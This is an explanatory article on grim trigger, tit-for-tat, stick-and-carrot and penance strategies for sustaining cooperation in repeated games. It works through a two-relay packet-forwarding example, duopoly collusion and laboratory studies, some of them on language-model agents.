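# Grim trigger and other punishment strategies for sustaining cooperation among autonomous agents

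## Repeated interaction and why agents need sanctions

An agent playing grim trigger in a repeated game cooperates until any player defects, then defects forever. Like other punishment strategies, it makes what an agent earns later depend on what it does now. The idea is about as old as the prisoner's dilemma. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play that game 100 times in succession, and John Nash sent them ten sentences of comment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), those sentences describe grim trigger and note that it is an equilibrium when the number of rounds is indefinite.

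Autonomous agents are software or machines that act without a person approving each step. Radio relays, pricing programs and assistants built on language models deal with other agents whose owners want different things. Often no court or common employer is close enough to intervene, so the people who build these agents have to rely on sanctions to sustain cooperation. A sanction is any response that lowers an agent's payoff because others believe it has defected.

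### Two relays that meet once

Two radio relays, A and B, belong to different firms. In each round, each relay receives traffic from the other firm's customers and either forwards it (cooperation) or drops it (defection). The table gives the payoffs, with A's first.

| | B forwards | B drops |
|---|---|---|
| **A forwards** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A drops** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are T (temptation) = 5, R (reward) = 3, P (punishment) = 1 and S (the sucker's payoff) = 0. A single interaction of this kind, with its choices and payoffs, is called a stage game.

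If B forwards, A earns 3 by forwarding and 5 by dropping. If B drops, A earns 0 by forwarding and 1 by dropping. Dropping is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both drop and earn 1 each when they could have earned 3. Any game with T > R > P > S has this structure and is a prisoner's dilemma. Work on repeated play usually adds the condition that R be at least the average of T and S. Here R is 3 and the average is 2.5, so the relays earn more by both forwarding than by taking turns exploiting each other.

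Mutual dropping is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Engineers met the problem in networks where devices forward each other's packets. *Coalition Games with Cooperative Transmission* (2008) points out that a node saves power by not forwarding, and *Cooperation Enforcement for Packet Forwarding Optimization in Multi-hop Ad-hoc Networks* (2012) takes a forwarding probability of zero as the equilibrium of a single stage. In *Nash Equilibria of Packet Forwarding Strategies in Wireless Ad Hoc Networks*, Félegyházi, Hubaux and Buttyán complained that researchers had proposed special incentive schemes for such networks without formally justifying the need for them.

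Language models behave much as the table predicts. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put six models from 2024 and 2025 in four one-shot dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. Five almost always defected. The oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

### What later rounds are worth

Suppose the relays now meet every round, with no announced end. B can then decide whether to forward in the next round based on what A does in this one. A strategy becomes a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of play, and the value of dropping a packet depends on what the other relay's rule prescribes next.

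To compare a gain today with a loss later, A needs to weight future payoffs. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* (Hoang, Lu and colleagues, 2015) interprets δ either as how much a player values a future payoff now or as the probability that another round follows. The mathematics is the same for both, and when both apply, δ is the product of the two numbers. A relay that expects the link to survive each round with probability 0.9 and weights the next payoff at 0.9 has a δ of 0.81.

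With δ = 0.8, mutual forwarding forever is worth

V = 3 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.8² × 3 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.8) = 15.

(Subtracting 0.8V from V cancels every term except the first 3, so 0.2V = 3 and V = 15.) Mutual dropping forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5. Suppose A drops once and B responds by dropping forever. A gains 2 today because it earns 5 instead of 3. From the next round on, the value of A's future payoffs falls from 15 to 5. That loss of 10 is one round away, so it is worth 8 today, and A ends up 6 worse off overall. Dropping can become worthwhile if δ is lower or B's response is milder, and the exact threshold depends on the punishment.

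Repetition helps an agent only if it has something to withhold. *Coalition Games with Cooperative Transmission* sets aside the repeated-game solution for nodes at the edge of a network because they need other nodes to carry their packets, while other nodes have little need for them. If relay B carried no traffic that mattered to A, no strategy of B's could make A forward B's packets.

### Credible threats

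Nash equilibrium is too weak a test for strategies that rest on threats. Suppose both firms announce that after one missing packet they will jam the other's channel forever, at a heavy cost to themselves. Each believes the other, both forward, and no jamming ever takes place. Neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Yet if a packet did go missing, each firm would save money by leaving the jammer switched off, and a partner that works this out has little to fear. (Jamming is a real proposal. Hoang and colleagues describe a scheme for shared radio channels in which honest users jam the packets of anyone whose throughput differs from the rest.)

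A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out empty threats by requiring that no agent gain by departing from its strategy after any history, including histories the strategies would never produce. Grim trigger's threat meets this requirement. After a defection, both relays drop forever. Against a relay that always drops, forwarding earns 0 and dropping earns 1, so neither relay can do better than carry out the threat.

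A relay could deviate in any pattern over any number of rounds. By the one-shot deviation principle, we can rule out a gain from any of these patterns by checking only that no agent gains by deviating once and then returning to its strategy. Hoang and colleagues state the principle for games of finite length, and it also holds for endless games with discounting.

### The folk theorem

Credible threats can support nearly any amount of cooperation if the players are patient. This result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a strong version. For two players, they showed that if the stage game can produce a pair of average payoffs, and each player gets more than it could guarantee itself against a hostile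 partner, then some subgame-perfect equilibrium delivers those payoffs when δ is close enough to 1.

A relay can guarantee itself 1 per round by always dropping, so an average of 3 each qualifies. Tewolde and colleagues give a short proof, for games in general, that covers payoffs above those of a stage-game equilibrium. The strategies prescribe a path of play, such as forwarding every round, and if anyone departs from it, all players switch permanently to the stage-game equilibrium. No player can gain by deviating alone from that equilibrium. A player who departs from the prescribed path gains a bounded amount in one round and loses in every later round, and the losses outweigh the gain when δ is near 1.

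The theorem allows too many equilibria. If A drops in every fifth round while B always forwards, A averages (4 × 3 + 5) / 5 = 3.4 and B averages (4 × 3 + 0) / 5 = 2.4. Both figures exceed 1, so sufficiently patient relays can also sustain this unequal arrangement, with B punishing any extra drop by A and A punishing any drop by B. Permanent mutual dropping is an equilibrium too, however impatient the relays are. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but it gives no reason to expect that two agents built by different firms will reach it.

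The experiments of Tewolde and colleagues support this. On a scale where 0 is everyone defecting and 1 is everyone cooperating, their mixed population of models averaged 0.07 in single games. When the same pairs played repeatedly, with a continuation probability of 0.8, the average rose to 0.59. That probability was well above the level needed for full cooperation to be an equilibrium in all four games, so theory alone cannot explain why the average fell 0.41 short. The average rose to 0.99 when the researchers simulated a population in which higher-scoring models replaced lower-scoring ones. This is encouraging, but the result was calculated from the scores of six models, not observed in a real market.

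### Who sees what

So far we have assumed that each relay sees exactly what the other did. Real evidence is less complete, and it matters who has it. Under public monitoring, all agents see the same evidence about past conduct, as when both firms read one shared log of delivered packets. The monitoring is still public if the log contains errors, because both firms see the same errors. Under private monitoring, each agent sees its own evidence, as when each relay counts only the acknowledgements that reach it.

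With a public log, both relays know when a punishment has begun and when it should end. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) extended the folk theorem to noisy public evidence. Its central condition is that, for any two players, no deviation by one may produce the same pattern of public outcomes as a deviation by the other. A log that records only how many packets were lost somewhere between A and B would fail this condition, because the relays could not tell from it whom to punish.

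Private evidence is harder to work with. A may start punishing a drop that B never made, and B will mistake the punishment for an unprovoked attack. According to Hoang and colleagues, the difficulty arises because the game no longer breaks down into similar smaller games that an analyst can solve one at a time, and because each player must infer statistically what the others are about to do. One remedy is to have the agents report what they saw, under strategies that give them an incentive to report honestly.

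### A known last round

Everything above depends on there being no known last round. Suppose both firms know that their contract ends after round 100. Round 100 is then like the single meeting, and both relays drop. In round 99, each relay can foresee that the other will drop in round 100 whatever happens now, so no threat remains to deter a drop, and both drop. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and to each earlier round, back to the first.

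This argument, backward induction, needs the stage game to have a single equilibrium, as the relay game does. In that case, as Hoang and colleagues explain, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the finite game repeats the stage equilibrium every round, however long the game. If a stage game has two equilibria, one better for the players than the other, the agents can make the choice between them in the last round depend on earlier conduct, which gives them a way to reward or punish that conduct.

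Cooperation can also unravel when the firms don't know exactly when the link will end. Some philosophers have argued that a commonly known upper limit is enough. If both firms are certain that the link cannot outlast round one million, they would defect in that round, and the backward induction starts there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a game with a constant probability of continuing has no upper limit. Cooperation still unravels if the chance of another round shrinks over time in a way both firms can calculate, as when a battery runs down on a known schedule, because at some computable round future punishment becomes too unlikely to deter defection.

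In long games of fixed length, people cooperate much as they do in open-ended ones, except near the end, which is not what backward induction predicts. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if a player thinks there is some chance that its partner follows tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last observed action), an equilibrium exists in which both defect only near the end. Other theorists explain the cooperation by limiting the players' computing power, since a program too small to count to the last round cannot plan to defect just before it. These results show that cooperation can be one equilibrium among many, but they depend on players being unsure of their partner's strategy or unable to count the rounds, and a designer would be unwise to rely on either in software.

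In practice, it helps to avoid an end date that both sides can count down to. A contract that renews on a rolling basis has no such date. Tewolde and colleagues avoided one in the laboratory by telling the models that another round was always possible, running exactly 15 rounds, and weighting each round's payoff by the probability that play would have reached it.

### When the players are machines

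The discount factor δ depends on how often the agents interact. A firm that discounts money at 5 per cent a year and whose relays play one round per second should weight the next round at less than two billionths below 1. Impatience then hardly matters, and δ depends mainly on the chance that the link closes, the partner is replaced or the partner's owner rewrites its software. This advantage holds only if detection is equally fast. If the log arrives once an hour, a relay can drop packets for 3,600 rounds before it faces any sanction, so the effective length of a round is an hour.

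Grim trigger needs only one stored bit, which a program never loses by accident. Agents built on language models, however, act on whatever part of the record they receive. Tewolde and colleagues showed their agents only the last three rounds. Grim trigger can still run on such a window, because the window always contains a defection while both agents keep defecting.

Because code can be copied, an old philosophical dispute has become practical. If A and B run identical software on identical inputs, they will make the same choice, earning 3 each if they forward and 1 each if they drop, so forwarding looks right even in a single meeting. If B instead matches A's choice with probability q, forwarding has an expected payoff of 3q and dropping has q + 5(1 − q), so forwarding is better when q exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71. Critics object that A's choice does not cause B's, and that A earns more by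 dropping whatever B does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both sides still have committed defenders. A vendor that supplies both relays can avoid the dispute because it chooses both strategies.

Finally, a machine can follow a rule that its owner fixed in advance. A person who threatens a punishment that would also hurt them may back down when the time comes, but a program will carry it out, and a partner that can read the program knows this. The philosopher Peter Danielson built programs that inspect one another before moving and cooperate only with those that would cooperate in return. Some did well against a range of opponents, but others can loop forever, each waiting to learn what the other will do. A fixed rule also binds the agent only if the owner can't change it, and most firms can push an update overnight. Subgame perfection therefore remains the safer standard,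 because it requires that a threat would still be in the agent's interest to carry out, which keeps the threat credible even if the owner can change the code.

The firm that owns relay A must therefore determine whether the threat outweighs the gain from a dropped packet at the δ it actually faces, and how hard and how long to punish. It must also decide what evidence justifies a punishment and how the relays return to forwarding when that evidence was wrong. If there are twenty relays instead of two, somebody has to take on the burden of punishing, and the firm may prefer to hand the job to a contract, a deposit or a third party. Once the agents are running, they may behave differently from their design, so someone has to test them, for instance by making a language-model agent defect once and recording how the others respond. With pricing programs, the tester may well be a competition authority,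 because the cooperation that punishment protects is a high price paid by customers.

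## Checking whether grim trigger can sustain cooperation

At δ = 0.8, relay A is 6 points worse off if it drops a packet and B then drops forever. The firms that own the relays need to know how far δ can fall before A gains by dropping. To find out, we compare what A earns by forwarding with what it earns by dropping.

Suppose both relays play grim trigger. If A keeps forwarding, it earns R every round, which is worth R / (1 − δ). If A drops now, it earns T once. From the next round B drops forever, A can do no better than drop too, and A earns P. That stream is worth T + δP / (1 − δ). Forwarding is at least as good as dropping if

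R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP. Rearranging gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, so the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

For the relays, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. When δ is exactly 0.5, both streams are worth 6, so A has no reason to prefer either. Because δ stays constant, A faces the same comparison every round, so if forwarding is the better choice in round 1, it still is in round 1,000.

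No other punishment can lower this threshold, because A can always secure 1 per round by dropping, and grim trigger already permanently limits A to that payoff. If δ is below 0.5, no strategy can keep both relays forwarding in every round. Shorter punishments generally need a higher δ than grim trigger.

Friedman (1971) published the general argument in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* ("supergame" is another name for a repeated game). His players threaten to return permanently to the stage-game equilibrium, as in the short proof of the folk theorem above. Most theorists at the time studied infinitely repeated games without discounting, and Fudenberg and Maskin name Friedman as an early exception.

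### Whether the relays would carry out the threat

The condition above covers histories in which nobody has dropped a packet. After a drop, neither relay gains by forwarding to a partner that always drops, whatever the value of δ. The threat is therefore credible even between impatient relays, but it deters dropping only if the relays are patient enough.

That reasoning considers only one relay changing its strategy at a time. After a drop, both firms get 1 per round when they could get 3, and at δ = 0.8 each would gain 10 by agreeing to start again. Farrell and Maskin (1989) argued in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that players who can talk after a defection may not carry out a punishment that also hurts the punisher. If A's owner expects B's owner to accept an apology and a fresh start, A can drop a packet, keep the extra 2 points and apologise. Grim trigger is most reliable between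 agents whose owners can't easily negotiate, or will restart only on terms that penalise the offender.

### What raises the threshold

The figure of 0.5 assumes that B learns of a drop before the next round. Suppose B discovers it only after L rounds. A will then drop throughout the delay, since B is going to punish it anyway, and earn T for L rounds before its payoff falls to P. Repeating the calculation with this longer gain gives

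δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

For the relays, δ must be at least 0.5^(1/L), which is about 0.87 when L is 5 and 0.93 when L is 10. If δ is purely the chance that the link survives another round, then δ^L, the chance that it survives until the punishment starts, must be at least one half. With one round per second and an hourly log, the link needs at least an even chance of lasting the hour.

A log that never records some drops has a similar effect. If B detects each drop with probability p, the relays need δ ≥ 1 / (1 + p). If B detects only one drop in four, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

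The number of agents matters too when a defector can take what all the others were earning. Suppose n identical firms sell the same product and all charge the price a monopolist would choose. They split the monopoly profit M, so each earns M/n per round. A firm that undercuts the others slightly captures the whole market and earns almost M for one round. The others then cut their prices to cost forever, and nobody earns anything. Setting T = M, R = M/n and P = 0 in the grim-trigger condition gives

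δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two firms need a δ of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and twenty need 0.95. Ten firms that take five rounds to notice a price cut need 0.9^(1/5), or about 0.98. Programs that observe and change prices every minute can have a δ very close to 1. At δ = 0.999, the condition would allow a thousand firms to hold the monopoly price. The harder problem for fast pricing programs is therefore reaching a common price and trusting rivals to keep to it.

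Each agent must meet the condition with its own payoffs and its own δ. If A has a δ of 0.9 and B has 0.4, perhaps because B's owner plans to replace it soon, B will drop. A can foresee this, so it drops too, despite its high δ. A could fix this by giving B 0.4 of its reward after every round in which both forward. B's reward then rises to 3.4 and its threshold falls to (5 − 3.4) / 4 = 0.4, which B just meets. A's reward falls to 2.6 and its threshold rises to 0.6, still well below its δ.

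The threat is also weaker against an agent that can leave. If A could abandon B after a drop and earn 2 per round elsewhere, then 2 replaces P in the condition and the threshold rises to (5 − 3) / (5 − 2), or about 0.67. If A could earn 3 elsewhere, the threshold would be 1, and no amount of patience would make the threat work. Combining an outside option worth 2 with a five-round detection delay raises the threshold further, to 0.67^(1/5), or about 0.92.

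Software agents can also escape punishment because their owners can often register them again under a new name. If B treats every unfamiliar relay as a cooperator, a banned relay regains everything it lost as soon as it returns. Suppose a new identity costs c. At δ = 0.8, the punishment takes away 10 points of future value, so a punished relay will buy a new identity whenever c is less than 10. It then loses only c, one round after the drop. Since a drop gains 2, deterrence requires 0.8c ≥ 2, so c must be at least 2.5. B could instead make newcomers earn its trust over several rounds, but this would also burden honest newcomers.

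### When an agent is unsure of its partner

Even if δ is above the threshold, grim trigger is the better choice only against a partner that also cooperates. Constant dropping is also an equilibrium, and a relay that forwards to a constant dropper earns 0 in the first round. Suppose A believes that B either plays grim trigger or always drops. A's payoffs are then as follows.

| | B plays grim trigger | B always drops |
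|---|---|---|
| **A plays grim trigger** | R / (1 − δ) | S + δP / (1 − δ) |
| **A always drops** | T + δP / (1 − δ) | P / (1 − δ) |

If A thinks the two possibilities equally likely, it should play grim trigger when the top row has the larger sum. The term δP / (1 − δ) appears once in each row and cancels. Multiplying what remains by 1 − δ gives

R + (1 − δ)S ≥ (1 − δ)T + P,

which rearranges to

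δ ≥ (T − R + P − S) / (T − S).

Game theorists call a strategy risk dominant if it is a best response to a partner that is equally likely to choose either strategy. For the relays, the risk-dominance threshold for grim trigger is (5 − 3 + 1 − 0) / (5 − 0) = 0.6. Between 0.5 and 0.6, grim trigger is an equilibrium, but constant dropping is the safer choice for an agent that knows nothing about its partner. If A and B each take five rounds to detect a drop, the threshold rises to 0.6^(1/5), or about 0.90.

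A may have better information about B's strategy than a 50–50 guess. If B is a constant dropper, A gets P − S = 1 less by playing grim trigger than by constantly dropping, whatever the value of δ. If B plays grim trigger, the advantage to A of playing it too, rather than constantly dropping, grows quickly with δ. So the higher δ is, the less confident A needs to be that B will play grim trigger.

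| δ | A's advantage if B plays grim trigger | Probability that B plays it, above which A should too |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 2.67 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 0.06 |

The payoff S appears in the risk-dominance condition but not in the grim-trigger condition. If a relay lost 5 points by forwarding to a dropper instead of earning nothing, the grim-trigger threshold would stay at 0.5 while the risk-dominance threshold would rise to 0.8. This difference lets experimenters test which condition better predicts behaviour.

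### What people do in the laboratory

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used axioms about how players choose among equilibria to derive a critical discount factor strictly above the usual grim-trigger threshold. For the prisoner's dilemma, it equals the risk-dominance threshold. They also ran experiments with payoffs for which the two thresholds give different predictions, and cooperation followed the stricter one. In one treatment, the payoffs were equivalent to the relays' except that S was −15. The continuation probability was 0.75, between the grim-trigger threshold of 0.5 and the risk-dominance threshold of 0.9, and very few people cooperated.

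Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. In the first round of each person's seventh repeated game, 14 per cent cooperated where grim trigger could not be an equilibrium, compared with 49 per cent where it could. When they divided the data by risk dominance instead, the figures were 16 and 56 per cent.

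Those averages don't separate the two conditions well, because most combinations that met one also met the other. In the combinations that met only the grim-trigger condition, Dal Bó and Fréchette found cooperation about as rare as in single games. Meeting the risk-dominance condition did not guarantee cooperation either. Two treatments with a δ of 0.875 both met it, but 86 per cent of people cooperated when the risk-dominance threshold was 0.4, and only about a third did when it was 0.8. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011) had reached this conclusion from the same researchers' own experiments. A designer who wants cooperation therefore needs a δ comfortably above the risk-dominance threshold.

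Experience also changes how strongly people respond to δ. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increased first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in people's first repeated game, and from 20 to 81 per cent in their fifteenth. People apparently have to learn what a long relationship is worth, partly from whether earlier partners cooperated. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) found that programs trained by trial and error generally cooperated less than people, particularly where cooperation was risky.

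### People facing a partner they know plays grim trigger

If uncertainty about the partner holds cooperation back, removing that uncertainty should bring behaviour closer to what the grim-trigger condition predicts. *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) tested this by having people play against a computer and telling them that it used grim trigger. The payoffs were T = 120, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 15, so the threshold was (120 − 75) / (120 − 30) = 0.5. To maximise expected points, a person should have cooperated in every round of games with δ above 0.5 and defected in every round of games with δ below 0.5.

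The participants were 100 students, supervised over video, and 149 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Everyone had to pass a quiz on the rules, then played 24 repeated games, four at each of six continuation probabilities from 0.1 to 0.7. The screen showed the continuation probability and the move the computer was about to make. In 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment in person with 101 other students and continuation probabilities of up to 0.85.

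| First-round cooperation | Students, by video | Online workers | Students, in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1 | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| δ = 0.4 | over half | over half | nearly half |
| Highest δ (0.7, 0.7 and 0.85) | 76% | 74% | 78% |

Cooperation rose with δ, but it did not jump from zero to 100 per cent at 0.5. Cooperating by mistake at 0.4 lost players few points, since constant cooperation had an expected value of 125 points and constant defection 140. The students in the video sessions responded to δ much more strongly than people usually do when they play each other. Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates from their survey data imply that even experienced players facing human partners would increase their cooperation only from 16 per cent at 0.1 to 63 per cent at 0.7. This difference supports the idea that doubt about the partner suppresses cooperation, although the comparison is between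 different experiments, and playing a computer also removes any concern for the other player's earnings.

Although they knew their partner's strategy, only 2 of the 100 students, 1 of the 149 online workers and 3 of the 101 students in the repeat made the best choice every time. Duffy and colleagues identified two kinds of error besides choosing the wrong first move.

One mistake was to cooperate after already defecting in the same game. The computer would never cooperate again, so cooperating lost the participant 15 points a round. About half of the participants in the original samples did this at least once, as did about three-fifths in the repeat, where the games were longer. The mistake became less common with practice but did not disappear. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking made it less often.

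The other was to cooperate for a while and then defect, apparently in the hope that the current round would be the last. The researchers call this end-timing. It resembles the gambler's fallacy, because the chance of another round stayed the same however long the game had lasted. In each sample, about 70 to 80 per cent of participants switched from cooperation to defection in this way at least once, though some of those switches may have been mistakes. In the original samples, end-timing became more common with experience. One student in the repeat cooperated for five rounds of a game with a δ of 0.85 and defected in the sixth, but the game went on for another nine rounds. The student earned 765 points but would have earned 1,125 by cooperating throughout.

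Misjudging when a relationship will end is a serious problem under grim trigger, because one mistake destroys all later cooperation. Even a threat that is strong enough in theory will not deter an agent that makes this mistake. These participants were people playing for small sums, so their error rates don't apply to software. Still, an owner who misjudges when a contract will end could build the same error into an agent's instructions.

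### What to estimate before relying on the threat

The owner of relay B can estimate most of the quantities in this section from its own records before turning on grim trigger. For the rest, it has to make a judgement about A and A's owner.

- The payoffs T, R, P and S for each agent, in money. For P, use the larger of what the agent would earn under punishment and what it could earn by leaving.
- Each agent's δ, including the chance that its owner replaces it or rewrites its software.
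- The longest likely delay between a defection and the response, and the share of defections that nobody notices. A deliberate defector will look for whatever the log records late or not at all.
- The number of agents whose earnings a single defector could capture.
- The price of a new identity, including any period in which newcomers earn less.
- The probability that the partner will cooperate from the start. If B's owner can publish its strategy in a form that A's owner can verify, this probability should rise.
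- The chance that the owners will agree to a fresh start after a defection, and what the offender would pay for it.
- The rate of false positives, meaning cooperative acts that the log records as defections. Under grim trigger a single one ends cooperation for good, so even a rare error shortens the expected life of the relationship and lowers the value of cooperating.

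## Choosing how hard and how long to punish

No punishment can keep the relays forwarding at a lower δ than grim trigger can, but grim trigger ends their cooperation for good after a single drop. To deter a gain of 2 points at δ = 0.8, it takes 8 points of future value from A, and B loses the same 8 points although it did nothing wrong. Both relays would lose less under a milder punishment if they ever had to carry it out. For now, we assume both relays see every drop accurately before the next round begins.

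### Punishing for a fixed number of rounds

Under limited punishment, both relays drop for k rounds after a defection and then return to forwarding. A relay that defects gains T − R at once, then earns P instead of R in each of the next k rounds. It has no reason to defect if

T − R ≤ (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δ^k).

For the relays, T − R and R − P are both 2, so the sum in the second bracket must be at least 1.

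| Rounds of punishment (k) | Lowest δ that deters a drop | A's net result from one drop at δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none below 1 | +0.40 |
| 2 | 0.618 | −0.88 |
| 3 | 0.544 | −1.90 |
| 4 | 0.519 | −2.72 |
| 5 | 0.509 | −3.38 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | −6.00 |

One round of punishment never suffices here, because A gains 2 points now and loses 2 points later, when they are worth less. One round could suffice if the temptation were smaller. If T were 4, it would deter any relay with a δ of at least 0.5.

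Three rounds of punishment deter almost every relay that grim trigger would deter, and afterwards both relays go back to earning 3. The threat is credible because a relay that forwarded before the punishment ended would lose a point without shortening it. Both relays need to agree on when the punishment started, which is easy with a shared log.

The last column of the table matters if the firms are unsure of their payoffs. Suppose the true temptation is 6 instead of 5, so that a drop gains 3. At δ = 0.8, A loses 2.88 from two rounds of punishment, which is slightly too little to deter the drop, and 3.90 from three. An extra round or two protects against such a misjudgement and has little downside.

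Punishments must be longer when detection is slow or patchy. With an hourly log, A can gain 2 points in every round of the hour before B responds, so the punishment must last more than an hour even if δ is almost 1. If the log arrives promptly but records only one drop in four, A loses only a quarter as much per drop on average, so the punishment must last at least five rounds.

### Tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat can also end a punishment after one round, yet it deters some relays that a single round of mutual dropping would not. Suppose B plays tit-for-tat and A drops once, earning 5. B drops in the next round, and if A forwards in that round, A earns 0 and B then returns to forwarding. Compared with forwarding in both rounds, A gains 2 and then loses 3, so A has no net gain from dropping if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3. The general condition is δ ≥ (T − R) / (R − S).

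A could also drop forever or alternate between dropping and forwarding. Dropping forever stops being profitable at δ = 0.5, as it does against grim trigger, and alternating stops being profitable at δ = 2/3. Tit-for-tat is therefore a Nash equilibrium for the relays when δ is at least 2/3.

Tit-for-tat is not subgame-perfect, because B would rather not retaliate. If A drops once and both relays then follow tit-for-tat, they alternate indefinitely, with B dropping while A forwards and then A dropping while B forwards. Starting from the round in which it retaliates, B earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5 / (1 − δ²). If B ignores the drop, both relays forward and B earns 3 / (1 − δ). Retaliating is at least as good for B only if δ is at most 2/3, but the threat deters A only if δ is at least 2/3, so both conditions hold only when δ is exactly 2/3. At δ = 0.8, B would get 13.9 by retaliating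 and 15 by letting the drop pass.

That leaves the single value δ = 2/3, where tit-for-tat fails after a different history. If both relays have just dropped, they drop forever under tit-for-tat, which is worth 3 to each. A relay that forwarded once instead would start the alternating pattern and get 6. In general, tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect only if defecting gains the same amount against a cooperator as against a defector, and δ takes one exact value. The relays don't meet the first condition, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

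Tit-for-tat may still work in a program that nobody can alter, but an owner who can edit the code has a reason to switch off the retaliation.

### Short, severe punishments

Mutual dropping already leaves each relay with only the 1 point per round it can always secure, so no permanent punishment can be harsher. Firms can often punish each other more harshly than by returning to ordinary competition, which still leaves them some profit. A price war can take that profit away.

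Suppose two firms each choose how much to produce. The price is 1 − Q, where Q is their combined output, and production costs nothing. Their combined profit is highest when each produces 1/4. In the stage-game equilibrium, each produces 1/3. The last row of the table shows a punishment in which each produces more than 1/3.

| | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm | Most a firm can earn by deviating alone |
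|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.141 |
| Competition | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Severe punishment | 5/12 | 1/6 | 0.069 | 0.085 |

If the firms punish a deviation by competing forever, the grim-trigger condition applies with T = 9/64, R = 1/8 and P = 1/9:

δ ≥ (9/64 − 1/8) / (9/64 − 1/9) = 9/17, or about 0.53.

Competition is a weak threat here because it costs a firm only about a ninth of its profit. Dilip Abreu found stronger punishments in *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986). He showed that the best punishments that treat all firms alike have a simple form, which he called stick and carrot. After a deviation, every firm produces so much that profits fall below the competitive level. If all firms comply, they return to the most profitable collusion they can sustain. Otherwise, the punishment starts again.

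Let the firms produce 5/12 each for one round after a deviation. A firm that breaks the collusive agreement gains 9/64 − 1/8 = 1/64. In the next round it earns 5/72 instead of 1/8, a loss of 1/18. Deviating therefore doesn't pay if δ/18 ≥ 1/64, which gives

δ ≥ 9/32, or about 0.28.

A firm must also be willing to take part in its own punishment. By cutting its output from 5/12 to 7/24 during the severe round, it could raise its profit by 1/64. But the next round would then be another severe one instead of a return to collusion, and the firm would lose 1/18 in that round. This is the same comparison as before, so the firm accepts the punishment whenever δ is at least 9/32. The innocent firm accepts it for the same reason. When δ is exactly 9/32, a punishment output below 5/12 would not deter deviations, and the firms would not carry out a punishment with a higher output.

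The threshold depends on how low the price can go. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter on implicit cartels, uses a model in which the price stops at zero. If each firm produces 1 in the punishment round, the price is zero whatever either firm does alone, so neither can gain by refusing. The threshold then falls to 1/8. If production is costly, the firms can even lose money while punishing. But a firm can always shut down, so it will accept losses only if later profits make up for them. The chapter shows that one very costly round and a longer price war can both reach this limit and then sustain the same collusive profits.

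Severity matters most to impatient firms. When δ is below 0.75, one round at an output of 5/12 each, followed by collusion, leaves a deviator with less than permanent competition would. Above 0.75, it leaves the deviator with more but still easily deters deviation. At δ = 0.9, for example, a deviator gains 0.016 and then loses 0.05 to the punishment. Patient firms can therefore use a one-round punishment that costs them far less than permanent competition.

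Agents can also respond to a weak threat by asking for less cooperation. If δ is 0.3, the threat of permanent competition is too weak to keep output at 1/4 each, but it can keep output at about 0.287 each. Each firm then earns 0.122, about four-fifths of the way from the competitive profit to the collusive one. The relays can't do this within a single round because they can only forward or drop, but agents that set a price, a quantity or a share of bandwidth often can.

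### The temptation to forgive

Farrell and Maskin's objection to grim trigger applies to all the credible punishments described so far, because they hurt the punisher as well as the offender. At the start of a three-round punishment with δ = 0.8, each relay would gain 4.88 points if both agreed to cancel it. In the duopoly, each firm would gain 1/18 if both skipped the severe round.

Farrell and Maskin found it inconsistent to assume that agents will coordinate on a good equilibrium at the start but can't do so again after a defection. They proposed a further test, weak renegotiation-proofness, which a strategy passes if it never leads the agents into a continuation that is worse for all of them than some other continuation of the same strategy. Grim trigger fails because it gives each agent 3 points per round before a drop but only 1 afterward.

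Their solution was to punish the offender in a way that benefits the victim. If A drops a packet, A must do penance by forwarding for a set number of rounds while B drops. A earns 0 in each of these rounds and B earns 5. Afterwards, both return to forwarding. If A refuses to forward during its penance, the penance starts again. If B fails to drop when it should, B becomes the offender and A's penance ends.

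B now has no reason to forgive, because it earns 5 per round during the penance and only 3 after it. No other pattern of play would make both relays better off, so they have nothing to negotiate.

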